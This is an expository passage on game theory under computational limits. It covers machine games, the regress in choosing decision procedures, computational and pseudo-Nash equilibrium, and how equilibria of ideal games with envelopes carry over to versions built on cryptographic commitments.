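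The example works only if the complexity function charges for more than running time. The randomised test's expected utility is an average over all sequences of coin tosses, so at least one fixed sequence does as well as the average. A player could build that sequence into a deterministic machine, which might be wrong about some numbers but would run just as fast and earn at least as much. For the randomised machine to be strictly better, the complexity function must also charge for storing the sequence, for instance by counting states, which the definition allows.

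Charging for coin tosses also separates mixed strategies, in which a player randomises once before the game, from behavioural strategies, in which the player randomises at each decision. In ordinary games the two are essentially equivalent for players who remember everything they have seen and done, as Kuhn proved in 1953. In a machine game, a player may be charged for coins the machine tosses, but not for a coin tossed beforehand to choose between two deterministic machines. Halpern and Pass use machines that toss their own coins, so the charge applies, and it can leave a game such as rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium.

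Information can be valuable because it saves computation, even when it changes none of the relevant probabilities. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret number between 1 and 1,000, worth $1,000,000 to whoever learns it, in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, so by the usual calculation they are worth nothing. But knowing them cuts the combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million, and people would pay for that. Passing on information can also take too much computation, so players may no longer be willing to report their full type to a trusted go-between.

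An ε-Nash equilibrium becomes an exact one if switching machines costs more than ε. In the earlier example, two players choose rock 34 percent of the time, and either could gain 0.01 by switching to paper. If each already has a machine that plays this way and any other machine costs an extra 0.02, neither will switch. Halpern and Pass consider such a switching cost natural for cryptographic protocols, because players can download the recommended program for free but would have to write any other program themselves.

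Halpern and Pass acknowledge that suitable charges can turn any strategies that machines can carry out into an equilibrium. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting always gains a player 2, but if every machine except "cooperate" carries an extra charge of 3, cooperating is best whatever the other player does. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know are not optimal, because switching takes effort. That is true, but a charge chosen to fit the behaviour doesn't explain it. The theory makes predictions only once someone fixes the complexity function on other grounds, as when Halpern and Pass use a small charge for memory to explain cooperation in the repeated game.

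### When computation is free

Halpern and Pass call a machine game computationally cheap if complexity doesn't affect payoffs. Payoffs then depend only on types and actions, as in an ordinary Bayesian game. With finitely many types, a player can change strategy for one type without a complexity penalty, so a best response on average is again a best response for every type that can occur.

Even then, an equilibrium of the ordinary game might be one that no machine can play. Halpern and Pass prove that a computationally cheap game has an equilibrium in machines under these conditions:

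- there are finitely many types;
- some fixed function of input length limits the length of every machine's output, so there are also finitely many actions;
- a machine can compute the payoffs and the probabilities of the types to any desired accuracy.

The first two conditions make the game finite, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium in ordinary strategies. That equilibrium may use irrational probabilities, and Nash found games with rational payoffs in which every equilibrium does. A machine can handle an irrational number such as √2 by computing its digits one after another, but there are real numbers that no machine can compute.

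Halpern and Pass write the conditions for equilibrium as a finite list of polynomial inequalities. A theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg implies that if such a list has a solution in the real numbers, it also has one in the computable numbers. So at least one equilibrium uses only probabilities that a machine can compute.

The machine must then choose actions with exactly those probabilities. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per action, each as long as that action's probability. It then tosses coins to produce the binary digits of a random number in the interval, and plays an action as soon as the digits show that the number lies in that action's piece. This happens after finitely many tosses with probability 1, but no fixed number of tosses is always enough. If three actions each have probability 1/3, for example, the digits may follow the binary expansion of 1/3 for a long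 time before the machine can decide. The lack of a limit on the number of tosses does no harm as long as computation is free.

### Who pays for finding the best machine?

These models charge players for running a machine but not for finding it. Rubinstein points out that choosing a machine can be harder than choosing a strategy in the ordinary repeated game, since the player has to weigh complexity as well as payoffs. He does not find this strange, because people often make complicated calculations about what instructions to give less capable subordinates, and he suggests that the subordinates may be the same person at a later time. His argument fits a firm that spends months on a simple rule for its sales staff, but not someone who has a minute to decide whether to test a number for primality.

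Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their players know how every machine performs without having to work it out, and can choose from all the machines without having to think of them first. A chess player, by contrast, has to work to come up with interesting lines of play.

Halpern and Pass's appeal to experience applies to people who have played a game many times and engineers who have tested their software. The complexity function can also include the effort of searching for a new machine, but the modeller then has to know that effort for every machine.

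Less experienced players may not know how long a computation will take, and the model can represent this uncertainty through nature's type. Suppose the charge for the full primality test is either 0.50 or 2.50, depending on nature's type, and the player considers both equally likely. The expected charge is 1.50, so the test earns 0.50 on average and the player should give up. If the lower charge has probability 0.9, the expected charge falls to 0.70 and the player should run the test.

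But the player needs these probabilities, and Halpern and Pass concede that calculating them may itself be costly. In the first case, a player who could find out the true cost in advance would run the test when the cost is low and give up when it is high. That earns 1.25 on average, so finding out is worth up to 0.25. To decide whether to find out, the player needs to know how much finding out would cost, which again raises the question of how the player gets that information.

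Halpern and Pass sketch a more ambitious reply, in which each player starts with a small set of machines that they understand. One of these machines "thinks", which may produce more machines to choose from or better estimates of how the known ones perform. At any point, the player can act or think more. This drops the assumption that players know every machine from the start. But a player still has to judge whether more thinking is worthwhile, and Halpern and Pass ask what "optimal" would mean for someone who has not yet worked out the relevant probabilities and payoffs.

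### The regress

Lipman (1991) had already made this objection to Rubinstein's approach and others like it in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. If people choose actions imperfectly because choosing well takes effort, there is little reason to expect them to choose their decision procedures perfectly. Adding a procedure for choosing procedures raises the same problem about how that procedure is chosen.

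In Lipman's example, a player chooses between a sure $100 and a payment that is $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The player can see the number, so in one sense they have all the information they need. But they do not know what it implies, so Lipman treats the payment as uncertain to the player. Some of the possibilities they consider may be logically impossible, as in Halpern and Pass's two states of nature, and the player computes to find out which ones to rule out.

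Besides choosing one of the two payments, the player can now use a calculator or look for an approximation, but they may not know how long this will take or whether the calculator can handle the number. To find out, they could buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language, but they may be unsure about those options too. Each new set of options brings new uncertainty, which creates more options.

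Lipman asks whether this process ever settles down. Let U(O) be the player's uncertainty about a set of options O, and let D(U(O)) be the options available once we include every way of resolving that uncertainty. The regress stops if some set satisfies

O = D(U(O)).

Such a set includes every way the player can improve their understanding, and the model covers all their uncertainty about every option in it.

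Repeating the step for levels 1, 2, 3 and so on does not always produce such a set. A procedure could use a calculation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end, so it would belong to no finite level. Lipman therefore continues the construction past all the finite levels, using infinite numbers, and proves that it eventually stops growing. The proof assumes a limit on how many aspects of the uncertainty one calculation can depend on, although the limit may be infinite. Without a limit, the set of calculations would always be too large for the model's description of the uncertainty to cover.

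The modeller works through these levels to describe the player's view of the situation completely; the player does not have to. After that, Lipman argues, the only sensible assumption is that the player chooses whatever seems best to them, even if they are badly mistaken. So a modeller can treat a person with limited rationality as someone who optimises, without contradiction.

This answers the objection of inconsistency but gives only limited support to machine games. Lipman proves that a suitable set of options and perceptions exists without showing how to construct one, and takes the player's perceptions as given. Halpern and Pass's equilibrium requires more, because players must respond to the actual cost of each machine, or at least to correct probabilities. In the 100-bit game, Lipman's argument supports giving up only if the player believes that a full test costs too much. If they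 mistakenly think the cost is low, they will run the test.

A player's perception of a game may also depend on details that a machine game leaves out, such as the order in which strategies are listed. Lipman imagines a player with 45,000 strategies, the first of which is worse than the second whatever the opponent does. The player will probably notice this when the two are adjacent, but may miss it if the better one is in row 20,000.

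## Third view: allow all polynomial-time machines and ignore tiny gains

A modeller who counts computation against a player's payoff has to know how much running each machine lowers that payoff. Cryptographers seldom know this about an attacker, so they let the attacker run any polynomial-time machine without penalty and look for codes that withstand all such machines. The third view lets every player choose among these machines without penalty.

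A player who guesses a 5-bit key is right 1 time in 32, and polynomial time has no meaning for a single key length. A security claim therefore has to cover a range of key lengths, and an equilibrium that relies on such a claim is an equilibrium of a sequence of games.

Besides keeping the same players throughout, the games G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on in a computational game must meet two conditions that Halpern, Pass and Seeman set:

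- every action in Gₙ is a string of bits, and some polynomial in n limits its length;
- polynomial-time machines can check whether a series of moves is legal, work out whose turn it is and compute the payoffs.

A strategy is one randomised machine for the whole sequence. Its input is the size n, what the player has seen so far and the coin tosses already used, and it must output an action in time polynomial in n. The machine receives n as a row of n ones. In binary, n has only about log₂ n digits, so a machine limited to time polynomial in that length could not write an n-bit message when n is large.

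### Why no machine is best

In the cryptographic version of the envelope game, player 1's coded message has n bits, and a key of n − 1 bits opens it. Suppose player 1 hides each option half the time and always reveals the key at the end. If player 2 picks by tossing a coin, each player wins half the time and player 2's average payoff is 0.

Player 2 can also try t different keys, chosen at random, before picking. The right key is among them with probability t/2ⁿ⁻¹. If so, player 2 sees the hidden option and wins. Otherwise, player 2 tosses the coin as before. Player 2's average payoff rises from 0 to t/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is about 6 × 10⁻³³ for n = 128 and a million keys.

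Nobody would care about such a gain, but a machine can always gain slightly more by trying one more key, just as it could by trying one more divisor in the factoring game. So no polynomial-time machine is a best response. Halpern, Pass and Reichman say that Dodis and colleagues noticed this problem in many cryptographic games and suggested ignoring negligible gains.

### Computational Nash equilibrium

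In the definition that Halpern, Pass and Seeman give, a profile M of polynomial-time machines is a computational Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every polynomial-time machine M′ᵢ, there is a negligible function ε such that, for all n,

Uᵢⁿ(M) ≥ Uᵢⁿ(M′ᵢ, M₋ᵢ) − ε(n),

where Uᵢⁿ is player i's expected payoff in Gₙ. In the envelope game, a player 2 who tries n³ keys gains n³/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is negligible, so the deviation doesn't count. A deviation that gained 1/n¹⁰ would count, even if it did so only for even n and gained nothing for odd n.

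In an ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.01, a player may still be able to gain up to 0.01 by deviating, however large the game becomes, whereas a negligible allowance shrinks towards 0. The version by Dodis and colleagues is similar, but its payoffs come from one fixed game and only the strategies depend on the key length.

### One allowance for all deviations

Halpern, Pass and Seeman let the allowance ε depend on the deviation. Halpern, Pass and Reichman instead require one negligible function δ that covers every deviation at every n, which gives a substantially different equilibrium concept.

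In the envelope game, player 2 can use a polynomial-time machine that tries up to n¹⁹ keys. At n = 128, n¹⁹ is 2¹³³, which is more than the number of keys, so the machine always finds the right one and player 2 gains a full point. For much larger n, the same machine finds the key with negligible probability. A negligible function specific to this machine therefore bounds its gains, even though that function equals 1 at n = 128.

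For any other n from 2 upwards, some larger or smaller power has the same effect. A single δ that covers all these machines must be at least 1 at every such n, so it isn't negligible. Machines that store a table of answers for one value of n cause the same problem. Read literally, the definition with a single δ therefore requires each player to do almost as well as a player with unlimited computing power, against whom cryptography is useless.

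Halpern, Pass and Reichman probably did not intend this. They remark that changing a machine's behaviour in finitely many games should not upset an equilibrium, which is true only if the allowance can depend on the deviation. The two definitions agree after a small repair, which keeps a single δ but lets each deviation's gain exceed it at finitely many n. To prove this, we list all the polynomial-time machines in order, each with its own allowance. We start with δ(n) = 1 and lower it to 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on, moving to 1/nᵏ only once the allowances of the first k machines stay below 1/nᵏ from then on. The resulting δ is negligible, and each machine's allowance exceeds it at only finitely many n.

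### The inversion game

Halpern, Pass and Reichman use a simple game to show how much the limit to polynomial time can matter. Chance draws a random n-bit string x, and both players see f(x), where f is a one-way function. Each player then outputs a string, and succeeds if f turns that string into the value they both saw. The payoffs are:

| | Player 2 succeeds | Player 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 succeeds | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
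| Player 1 fails | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Let p₁ and p₂ be the players' chances of success. Player 1's expected payoff is the chance that only player 1 succeeds minus the chance that only player 2 does. The chance that both succeed is part of both p₁ and p₂, so it cancels, leaving an expected payoff of exactly p₁ − p₂.

With unlimited computing power, a player can try all 2ⁿ strings and be certain to succeed. In each single game, the only equilibrium is for both players to find a correct answer. Outputting a random string is far from an equilibrium. If f is one-to-one and n = 10, a random string succeeds 1 time in 1,024, so a player who switches to a full search gains about 0.999.

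Because f is one-way, every polynomial-time machine has a negligible chance of succeeding in this search as n grows, so switching machines cannot raise p₁ or p₂ by more than a negligible amount. Two players who output random strings are therefore in computational Nash equilibrium, although they are not in equilibrium in the single games.

The same argument applies to every other pair of polynomial-time machines. Both players could output a row of zeros, or one could search for n¹⁰ steps while the other gives up at once, and either pair would be an equilibrium. Running time carries no penalty under this view, so a player has no reason to avoid a hopeless search. Under the second view, even a small penalty would be a reason to stop. Ignoring negligible gains doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. Halpern, Pass and Reichman construct a game with many such puzzles, of increasing difficulty, that has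 no equilibrium.

They also restrict their definition to games with bounded payoffs, in which every payoff other than 0 has a size between two positive constants. Without this restriction, dividing all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number can change the equilibria, which it doesn't do in ordinary game theory. For example, if we divide all the payoffs in the primality game by 2ⁿ, no player can gain more than 1,002/2ⁿ, so a machine that always gives the wrong answer becomes an equilibrium.

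### Comparing averages over many plays

Psomas and colleagues propose a different way to ignore gains too small for players to notice. They find computational Nash equilibrium cumbersome, because it applies only to sequences of games in a special form, and too sensitive to large payoffs. They suspect that this complexity is why few economists have adopted such definitions.

Their alternative, pseudo-Nash equilibrium, imagines a player who tries out a deviation while the others keep to their strategies. (Chou and Geanakoplos used the same name in 1985 for an unrelated idea.) The player plays the game m times with the recommended strategy and m times with the deviation. Let Ū be the average payoff from the first set of plays and Ū′ the average from the second. Psomas and colleagues look at the difference

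Pr(Ū′ ≥ Ū) − Pr(Ū ≥ Ū′).

Ties count in both terms, so they cancel. The difference is close to 1 if the deviation nearly always looks better, close to −1 if it nearly always looks worse, and 0 if it is equally likely to look better or worse.

The number of plays, m, grows with the size n of the game. A profile is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium if, for every player, every deviation and every constant c ≥ 1, there is a constant d > c such that with m = nᵈ plays the difference is below 1/nᶜ for all large enough n. In other words, no deviation looks noticeably better to a player who can make polynomially many plays.

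Psomas and colleagues considered letting the player use any polynomial-time test on the payoffs, as in the definition of computational indistinguishability. Such a test can easily tell a payoff of plus or minus 1 from a payoff of plus or minus 10. But if a fair coin decides the sign, both average 0, and standard game theory treats them as equally good, as does a comparison of averages.

### The same as Nash equilibrium in fixed games

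In a fixed game the payoffs do not depend on n, so a larger n only means more plays. Psomas and colleagues prove that a profile in a fixed game with bounded payoffs is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium.

If a deviation has a higher expected payoff, it almost always looks better after enough plays, because both averages settle close to their expected values. In the earlier example, where both players choose rock 34 percent of the time, switching to paper gains 0.01 a round. After 50,000 rounds with each strategy, paper has the higher average about 97 percent of the time, and this approaches 100 percent with more rounds. So the pair is not a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, although it is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.01. By the same reasoning, a deviation with a lower expected payoff almost always looks worse.

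When the expected payoffs are equal, the gap between the two averages roughly follows a bell curve centred on 0, so each strategy has the higher average about half the time. Any departure from an even split shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. With m = n²ᶜ⁺² plays, it falls below 1/nᶜ once n is large, which is why the definition allows d to be larger than c.

### A rare and enormous payoff

The two definitions come apart when payoffs grow with n. Psomas and colleagues compare a steady strategy, which pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, with a long shot that pays 4ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ and otherwise nothing. We can think of the long shot as an attempt to break a code. The steady strategy is worth 1 on average and the long shot is worth 2ⁿ. The next table shows what a player would see after n³ plays of the long shot:

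| Size n | Number of plays | Expected payoff per play | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 62 percent |
| 20 | 8,000 | about 1 million | 0.8 percent |
| 40 | 64,000 | about 1.1 trillion | about 6 in 100 million |

At n = 40, a player who tries the long shot 64,000 times almost certainly ends up with nothing, while the steady strategy averages about 1. Playing more times only means that this happens at a larger n. With n¹⁰ plays, the player would see nearly 10,000 successes at n = 40, but at n = 100 the chance of seeing even one is about 1 in 13 billion.

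If these are a player's only two options, the steady strategy is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium. It is not a computational Nash equilibrium, because switching to the long shot gains 2ⁿ − 1 on average.

### The guessing games

Psomas and colleagues illustrate the problem with two guessing games. In the first, player 1 commits to a string of n bits and player 2 tries to guess it. Player 2 gets 1 for guessing every bit correctly and −1 otherwise. If the commitment is perfectly secure, both players choose at random. If the commitment is a coded message, player 2 does slightly better by trying to break the code before guessing, so random choice is not an exact equilibrium, even among polynomial-time players. Random choice is still a computational Nash equilibrium, because the payoffs are small and the extra chance of success is negligible.

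The second game has larger payoffs. Player 2 gets 2ᵏ for guessing k bits correctly, and player 1 loses the same amount. With n = 2 and a random string, player 2 gets 1, 2 or 4 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, for an average of 2.25. In general, each bit multiplies the payoff by 1 or 2 with equal probability, for an average factor of 3/2. The bits are independent, so any guess earns (3/2)ⁿ on average.

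Psomas and colleagues first describe a version of this game without cryptography, in which player 1 picks a string in secret. They write that random choice is the unique Nash equilibrium but "cannot be proven to be" a computational one. The second claim is wrong. If player 1 picks at random, every guess by player 2 earns exactly (3/2)ⁿ on average, whatever machine produced it, so no deviation gains anything. Likewise, if player 2 guesses at random, player 1 loses (3/2)ⁿ on average with any string. Random choice therefore satisfies the definition of computational Nash equilibrium with an allowance of 0. The same is true of any strategies that polynomial-time machines can play and that form an exact Nash equilibrium in every game Gₙ, because the computational definition covers fewer deviations and allows small gains.

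The result changes if player 1 uses pseudorandom bits. A pseudorandom generator is a polynomial-time machine that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer one that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from true coin tosses. If player 1 stretches a seed of n/4 bits into the n bits of the secret string, player 2 can guess a seed at random, run the same generator and submit its output.

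For n = 400 the seed has 100 bits, so player 2 guesses it with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰ and then wins 2⁴⁰⁰. This possibility alone contributes 2³⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, to player 2's expected payoff, while a random guess earns about 3 × 10⁷⁰ on average. The advantage grows with n, so player 1's pseudorandom string and player 2's random guess do not form a computational Nash equilibrium. The same attack works for any seed shorter than about 0.41n bits.

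The pair is still a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, as Psomas and colleagues say. In polynomially many plays, player 2 almost never guesses the seed, and no polynomial-time machine can distinguish the payoffs from those with true coin tosses. So the two definitions disagree about this game, but only when the coins are pseudorandom.

A version with a cryptographic commitment raises a similar difficulty. If player 2 can break the commitment with probability μ(n), trying to do so gains roughly 2ⁿ × μ(n). Cryptographic security ensures only that μ is negligible, and a negligible probability such as 1/2^√n still gives an enormous gain when multiplied by 2ⁿ. Psomas and colleagues conclude that random choice is not necessarily a computational Nash equilibrium here, and that finding one would require the exact probability of breaking the commitment, which cryptographers cannot supply.

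### Whether rare gains should count

Both of these failures depend on the units of payoff. If we divide all payoffs in the second guessing game by 2ⁿ, the largest possible payoff is 1, the gain from guessing the seed or breaking the code is negligible, and random or pseudorandom choice is a computational Nash equilibrium again. Changing the units does not affect which strategies form a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, because dividing both averages by the same number does not change which is larger. This is an advantage for studying games whose payoffs grow with n. Psomas and colleagues see no reason to exclude such games, or to allow payoffs to grow only polynomially.

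An expected-utility maximiser can answer that rare but vast gains should count. In expected-utility theory, payoffs are numbers that describe which gambles a player prefers. If success is worth 4ⁿ to a player, then by definition the player prefers a 1/2ⁿ chance of it to a certain payoff of 1. A player who turns the gamble down must value success at less than 4ⁿ, so the modeller has written down the wrong payoffs.

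Pseudo-Nash equilibrium also ignores rare disasters. Suppose that at n = 40 a player can give up 1 point to remove a 1-in-a-trillion risk of losing 4⁴⁰ points, which is about 10²⁴. In almost every series of trials, a player who gives up the point looks exactly 1 point worse off. So giving it up is not a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, although the average loss from the risk is about a trillion points.

Psomas and colleagues defend their definition as a description of a player who can think through only a limited number of plays. But a player who knows the odds can work out the gamble's expected value without trying it, because even a machine with very little time can multiply 4ⁿ by 1/2ⁿ. The defence is more convincing for code-breaking, where nobody can do this calculation because nobody knows the exact chance of success. Psomas and colleagues also conjecture a link to prospect theory, Kahneman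 and Tversky's psychological account of how people choose between risky options. In that theory, people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight, and only ignoring them would fit pseudo-Nash equilibrium.

The complaint that the older definition is cumbersome is partly fair, because pseudo-Nash equilibrium applies to any game and, in a fixed game, requires no knowledge of cryptography. But for games with cryptography, Psomas and colleagues also need a size parameter, polynomial-time machines and efficiently computable payoffs. Under either definition, a theorist can often avoid these details by analysing a simpler game with ideal devices and then transferring its equilibrium to the game with cryptography.

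If payoffs are bounded, every pseudo-Nash equilibrium in polynomial-time machines is a computational Nash equilibrium. A deviation that gains 1/nᶜ for infinitely many n would be detectable in the average payoffs after somewhat more than n²ᶜ plays, which is still polynomial in n. The converse does not hold. Suppose a player can choose between guaranteed payoffs of 1 and 1 + 1/2ⁿ. Taking 1 is a computational Nash equilibrium because switching gains only a negligible amount, but it is not a pseudo-Nash equilibrium because the other option has the higher average over any number of plays.

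## When an equilibrium of an ideal game carries over to its cryptographic version

In the envelope game, player 1 seals a bit, 0 or 1, in an envelope, and player 2 then picks a bit. Player 1 wins only by opening the envelope to show a different bit from player 2's pick. Solving this game requires no cryptography. In equilibrium, player 1 seals each bit with probability 1/2 and opens the envelope whenever that wins, player 2 picks each bit with probability 1/2, and each player wins half the time.

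If the players are in different cities, player 1 can send a coded message instead of the envelope. The players would like to know that the same strategies are still an equilibrium without studying every possible attack on the code. Halpern and colleagues give conditions under which the strategies still form a computational Nash equilibrium, which ignores negligible expected gains. Psomas and colleagues prove a similar theorem for pseudo-Nash equilibrium, which compares average payoffs over many plays.

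### An envelope made of code

To commit to a bit, player 1's machine combines it with random coin tosses to compute an n-bit commitment, which player 1 sends at once, and an (n − 1)-bit key, which player 1 keeps. To open the envelope, player 1 sends the key, and player 2 runs a fixed procedure on the commitment and the key to recover the bit. To destroy the envelope, player 1 sends any other string, and the procedure returns a failure.

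A commitment scheme needs two properties:

- Hiding: commitments to 0 and commitments to 1 are computationally indistinguishable.
- Binding: player 1 cannot open a commitment to show a different bit from the original one.

If the commitment didn't hide the bit, player 2 would read it, copy it and always win. Player 1 would always win if the commitment weren't binding, by waiting for player 2's pick and then revealing the opposite bit.

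A standard construction uses a one-way permutation, which is a one-way function f for which each string of a given length is the output of exactly one input of that length. Player 1 chooses a random key r and sends f(r) followed by one more digit. That digit is the bit itself or its opposite, depending on a property of r that is easy to check given r. But a polynomial-time machine that is given only f(r) can do barely better than chance at guessing whether r has the property.

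Suppose n is 4, the key is 101, f turns 101 into 011, and 101 has the property for which player 1 reverses the bit. To commit to 0, player 1 sends 0111. No other key produces 011, so player 1 cannot later convincingly claim to have committed to 1. Player 2 could try all eight keys here, but for n = 128 there are about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Binding is perfect in this scheme, but hiding holds only against players with limited computing power. Psomas and colleagues note that no scheme can make both perfect. If a commitment is consistent with only one bit, a player with unlimited time can find that bit by trying every key.

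### When one game represents another

Halpern and colleagues say that a computational game G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on represents an underlying game G if four conditions hold:

- All the games have the same players.
- Each history of Gₙ stands for one history of G, with the same number of moves by the same players in the same order, and nothing in G is left without a counterpart in Gₙ.
- When play ends, each player's payoff in Gₙ equals the payoff in the history of G that it stands for.
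- Each strategy in G has a translation into a polynomial-time machine, and if one player departs from the translation, some strategy in G can mimic the result.

For the envelope game, the histories match up as follows:

| Move in the coded game | Move in the envelope game |
|---|---|
| Player 1 sends a commitment to 0 | Player 1 seals 0 |
| Player 1 sends a commitment to 1 | Player 1 seals 1 |
| Player 2 sends 0 or 1 | Player 2 picks 0 or 1 |
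| Player 1 sends the right key | Player 1 opens the envelope |
| Player 1 sends any other string | Player 1 destroys the envelope |

Many histories of Gₙ can stand for the same history of G. For example, at n = 128 there are 2¹²⁷ commitments to 0, all of which stand for sealing a 0.

The match between histories must also ensure that if a player cannot tell two histories of Gₙ apart, the player cannot tell the corresponding histories of G apart either. The reverse need not hold, since commitments to 0 and to 1 are different strings in Gₙ but correspond to envelopes that look the same in G.

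A translated strategy must produce the same outcome probabilities as the original, up to a negligible total difference. The difference can't always be zero, because a machine that tosses n fair coins can come within 1/2ⁿ of a probability such as 1/3 but can't match it. The player must also be able to work out in polynomial time which move of G the translated machine is making.

The requirement about departures is the hardest to check. Suppose one player uses an arbitrary polynomial-time machine while the others keep to their translations. For each n, that player must have a strategy in G whose outcomes no polynomial-time test can distinguish from the machine's. The strategy may change with n because a machine could, for example, commit to 0 when n is even and to 1 when n is odd.

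Player 1 meets this requirement easily. Whatever machine player 1 uses, it commits to 1 with some probability and later sends the right key with some probability. Player 1 can seal 1 in a real envelope and later open it with the same probabilities.

For player 2, the requirement depends on hiding. Suppose a machine picks 1 with probability 0.7 after a commitment to 1, but with probability 0.5 after a commitment to 0. No strategy in the envelope game can do this, since player 2 picks without any information about the bit. But the machine would distinguish the two commitments with an advantage of 0.2, which hiding rules out for polynomial-time machines. For any such machine, the two probabilities can differ only by a negligible amount, so player 2 can mimic it in the envelope game by picking 1 with the machine's overall probability of picking 1.

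### What an information set means in the coded game

Halpern and colleagues show that when Gₙ represents G and everyone uses translated strategies, what a player sees in two histories of Gₙ is computationally indistinguishable if the corresponding histories of G are in the same information set. Player 2's information set in the envelope game is an example.

To see why, suppose some polynomial-time test could tell the two cases apart. The player could run the test and choose a move based on the result, which would make the move depend on which history had occurred. No strategy in G can do this, so the requirement that G can mimic every departure would fail.

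An information set in a simple model can therefore represent either a player who has not received some information or a player who has received it in a form that would take too long to decode.

These situations differ when player 1 is careless. If player 1 always uses an all-zero key, player 2 can try that key and read the bit at once. What player 2 can learn in the coded game depends on how player 1 behaves. In an ordinary game, a player who cannot tell two histories apart still cannot do so after learning the other player's exact strategy, provided both histories can occur under it.

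### Why equilibria carry over

Halpern and colleagues prove that if a computational game represents G, the translation of every Nash equilibrium of G is a computational Nash equilibrium. Take a Nash equilibrium σ of G in which player i's expected payoff is u. The argument has four steps:

1. The translated machines produce almost the same probabilities of outcomes as σ, so player i's payoff from them is within a negligible amount of u.
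2. Suppose player i switches to another polynomial-time machine M′. For each n, some strategy σ′ₙ in G leads to outcomes that are computationally indistinguishable from those of M′.
3. A simple test is to check whether play ended in one particular outcome. Since this test cannot distinguish M′ from σ′ₙ, each outcome has almost the same probability under both. G has finitely many outcomes with fixed payoffs, so the expected payoffs from M′ and σ′ₙ also differ by a negligible amount.
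4. Because σ is a Nash equilibrium, σ′ₙ earns player i at most u.

M′ therefore earns at most u plus a negligible amount, and switching to it gains only a negligible amount. In the coded envelope game, this means that no polynomial-time attack on the commitment gains Player 2 more than a negligible amount over tossing a coin, whether the attack tries a million keys or uses a method nobody has thought of yet.

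Together with Nash's theorem, this guarantees that an equilibrium exists whenever a computational game represents a finite game. Halpern and colleagues prove a similar theorem for sequential equilibrium, which also requires players to act sensibly after unexpected moves.

The main benefit for a protocol designer is a division of labour. A cryptographer proves once that the protocol represents a simple game, and a game theorist can then look for equilibria in that game.

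### Why the coded game can have more equilibria

The theorem does not hold in reverse, as Halpern and colleagues show by changing the payoffs so that the players want to match. Both get 1 if player 2 picks the bit that player 1 sealed, 0 if not, and −1 if player 1 does not open the envelope. With a real envelope, this game has three equilibria: both players always choose 0, both always choose 1, or both toss a coin and match half the time.

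In the coded version, player 1 can toss a coin to choose the bit but always use the same key, which player 2 knows. Player 2 then reads the bit and matches it every time. Both get 1, the highest payoff in the game. Neither can gain by switching strategies, so this is a computational Nash equilibrium.

No pair of strategies with a real envelope produces the same result. Player 2 must pick a bit without knowing which one player 1 sealed, so if player 1 seals each bit half the time, they match only half the time. They can match every time only if they settle on the same bit in advance.

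Instead of using a fixed key, player 1 could choose one at random from a list of 1,000 keys that player 2 also has, and player 2 could try them all. The coded message therefore lets player 1 give player 2 a hint about its contents, which the ideal game does not allow.

This doesn't contradict the requirement about departures, because that requirement covers only one player departing at a time, and the new equilibrium requires both to depart together. If player 1 uses a guessable key but player 2 keeps to a translated strategy, player 2 ignores the message and the hint has no effect.

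Solving the ideal game therefore shows that certain behaviour is stable in the cryptographic version, but other behaviour may be stable there too. This may be enough for a designer who only wants to recommend a protocol. Someone who wants to predict what players will do, or to rule out hidden coordination between them, needs to study the cryptographic version directly.

### What representation leaves out

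In some commitment schemes, binding is only computational. The same string can open as 0 with one key and as 1 with another, but finding both keys takes too long. Such a string has no definite counterpart in the envelope game, because it stands for neither a sealed 0 nor a sealed 1. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not cover these schemes, or protocols that need several messages to carry out one ideal move. They suggest that the match might have to depend on what the machines know as well as on their moves, but leave this for later work.

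Representation also excludes games in which computation reduces a player's payoff, because payoffs must be the same in both games. A history records the players' moves but not how much computation produced them. Two machines can send identical messages after very different amounts of computation, and in such a game they would receive different payoffs.

The charge can also destroy the equilibrium. Suppose each coin toss lowers a player's payoff by 0.001. At n = 128, player 1 tosses 127 coins to choose a key and so loses 0.127. The translated player 2 picks without looking at the message, so player 1 could use an all-zero key, avoid that loss and still win half the time. Honest commitment is then no longer a best response.

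A fixed cost for a move, such as the price of an envelope, causes no such problem because both games can include it. But the cost of choosing a key grows with n, while the payoffs of the underlying game do not depend on n. Games with such costs need a different way of comparing protocols, called universal implementation.

### Replacing ideal devices under pseudo-Nash equilibrium

Psomas and colleagues start with a game in which machines can use an ideal device, such as a perfect envelope. They replace every use of the device with a cryptographic protocol, without matching histories move by move. If the original machines form a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, so do the machines that run the protocol.

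The protocol must satisfy simulation-based security. For every way one participant can depart from the protocol, a polynomial-time machine called a simulator must be able to produce a matching departure in the game with the ideal device. No polynomial-time observer who chooses the participants' inputs and sees their outputs should be able to tell which of the two games is being played.

To prove the theorem, suppose that some departure looks noticeably better in the game with the protocol. The simulator turns it into a departure in the ideal game with computationally indistinguishable payoffs. The recommended strategies also have indistinguishable payoffs in the two games. Comparing averages over polynomially many plays is a polynomial-time test, so replacing one game's payoffs with the other's can't noticeably change how often each strategy has the higher average. The departure in the ideal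 game therefore looks noticeably better too, which contradicts the assumption that the recommended strategies are a pseudo-Nash equilibrium of the ideal game.

This approach allows a protocol to use many messages for one ideal move, and allows payoffs to grow exponentially with n as long as a polynomial-time machine can compute them. Representation requires a fixed finite game, so payoffs are bounded.

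The additional freedom requires more of the commitment scheme. Psomas and colleagues use a framework called Universal Composability, in which hiding and binding are not enough. No two-party commitment scheme meets the framework's full standard without some trusted setup, such as a public random string. The theorem also assumes that each player chooses one machine at the start, so unlike the sequential version of representation, it doesn't address whether players would carry out a threat later in the game.

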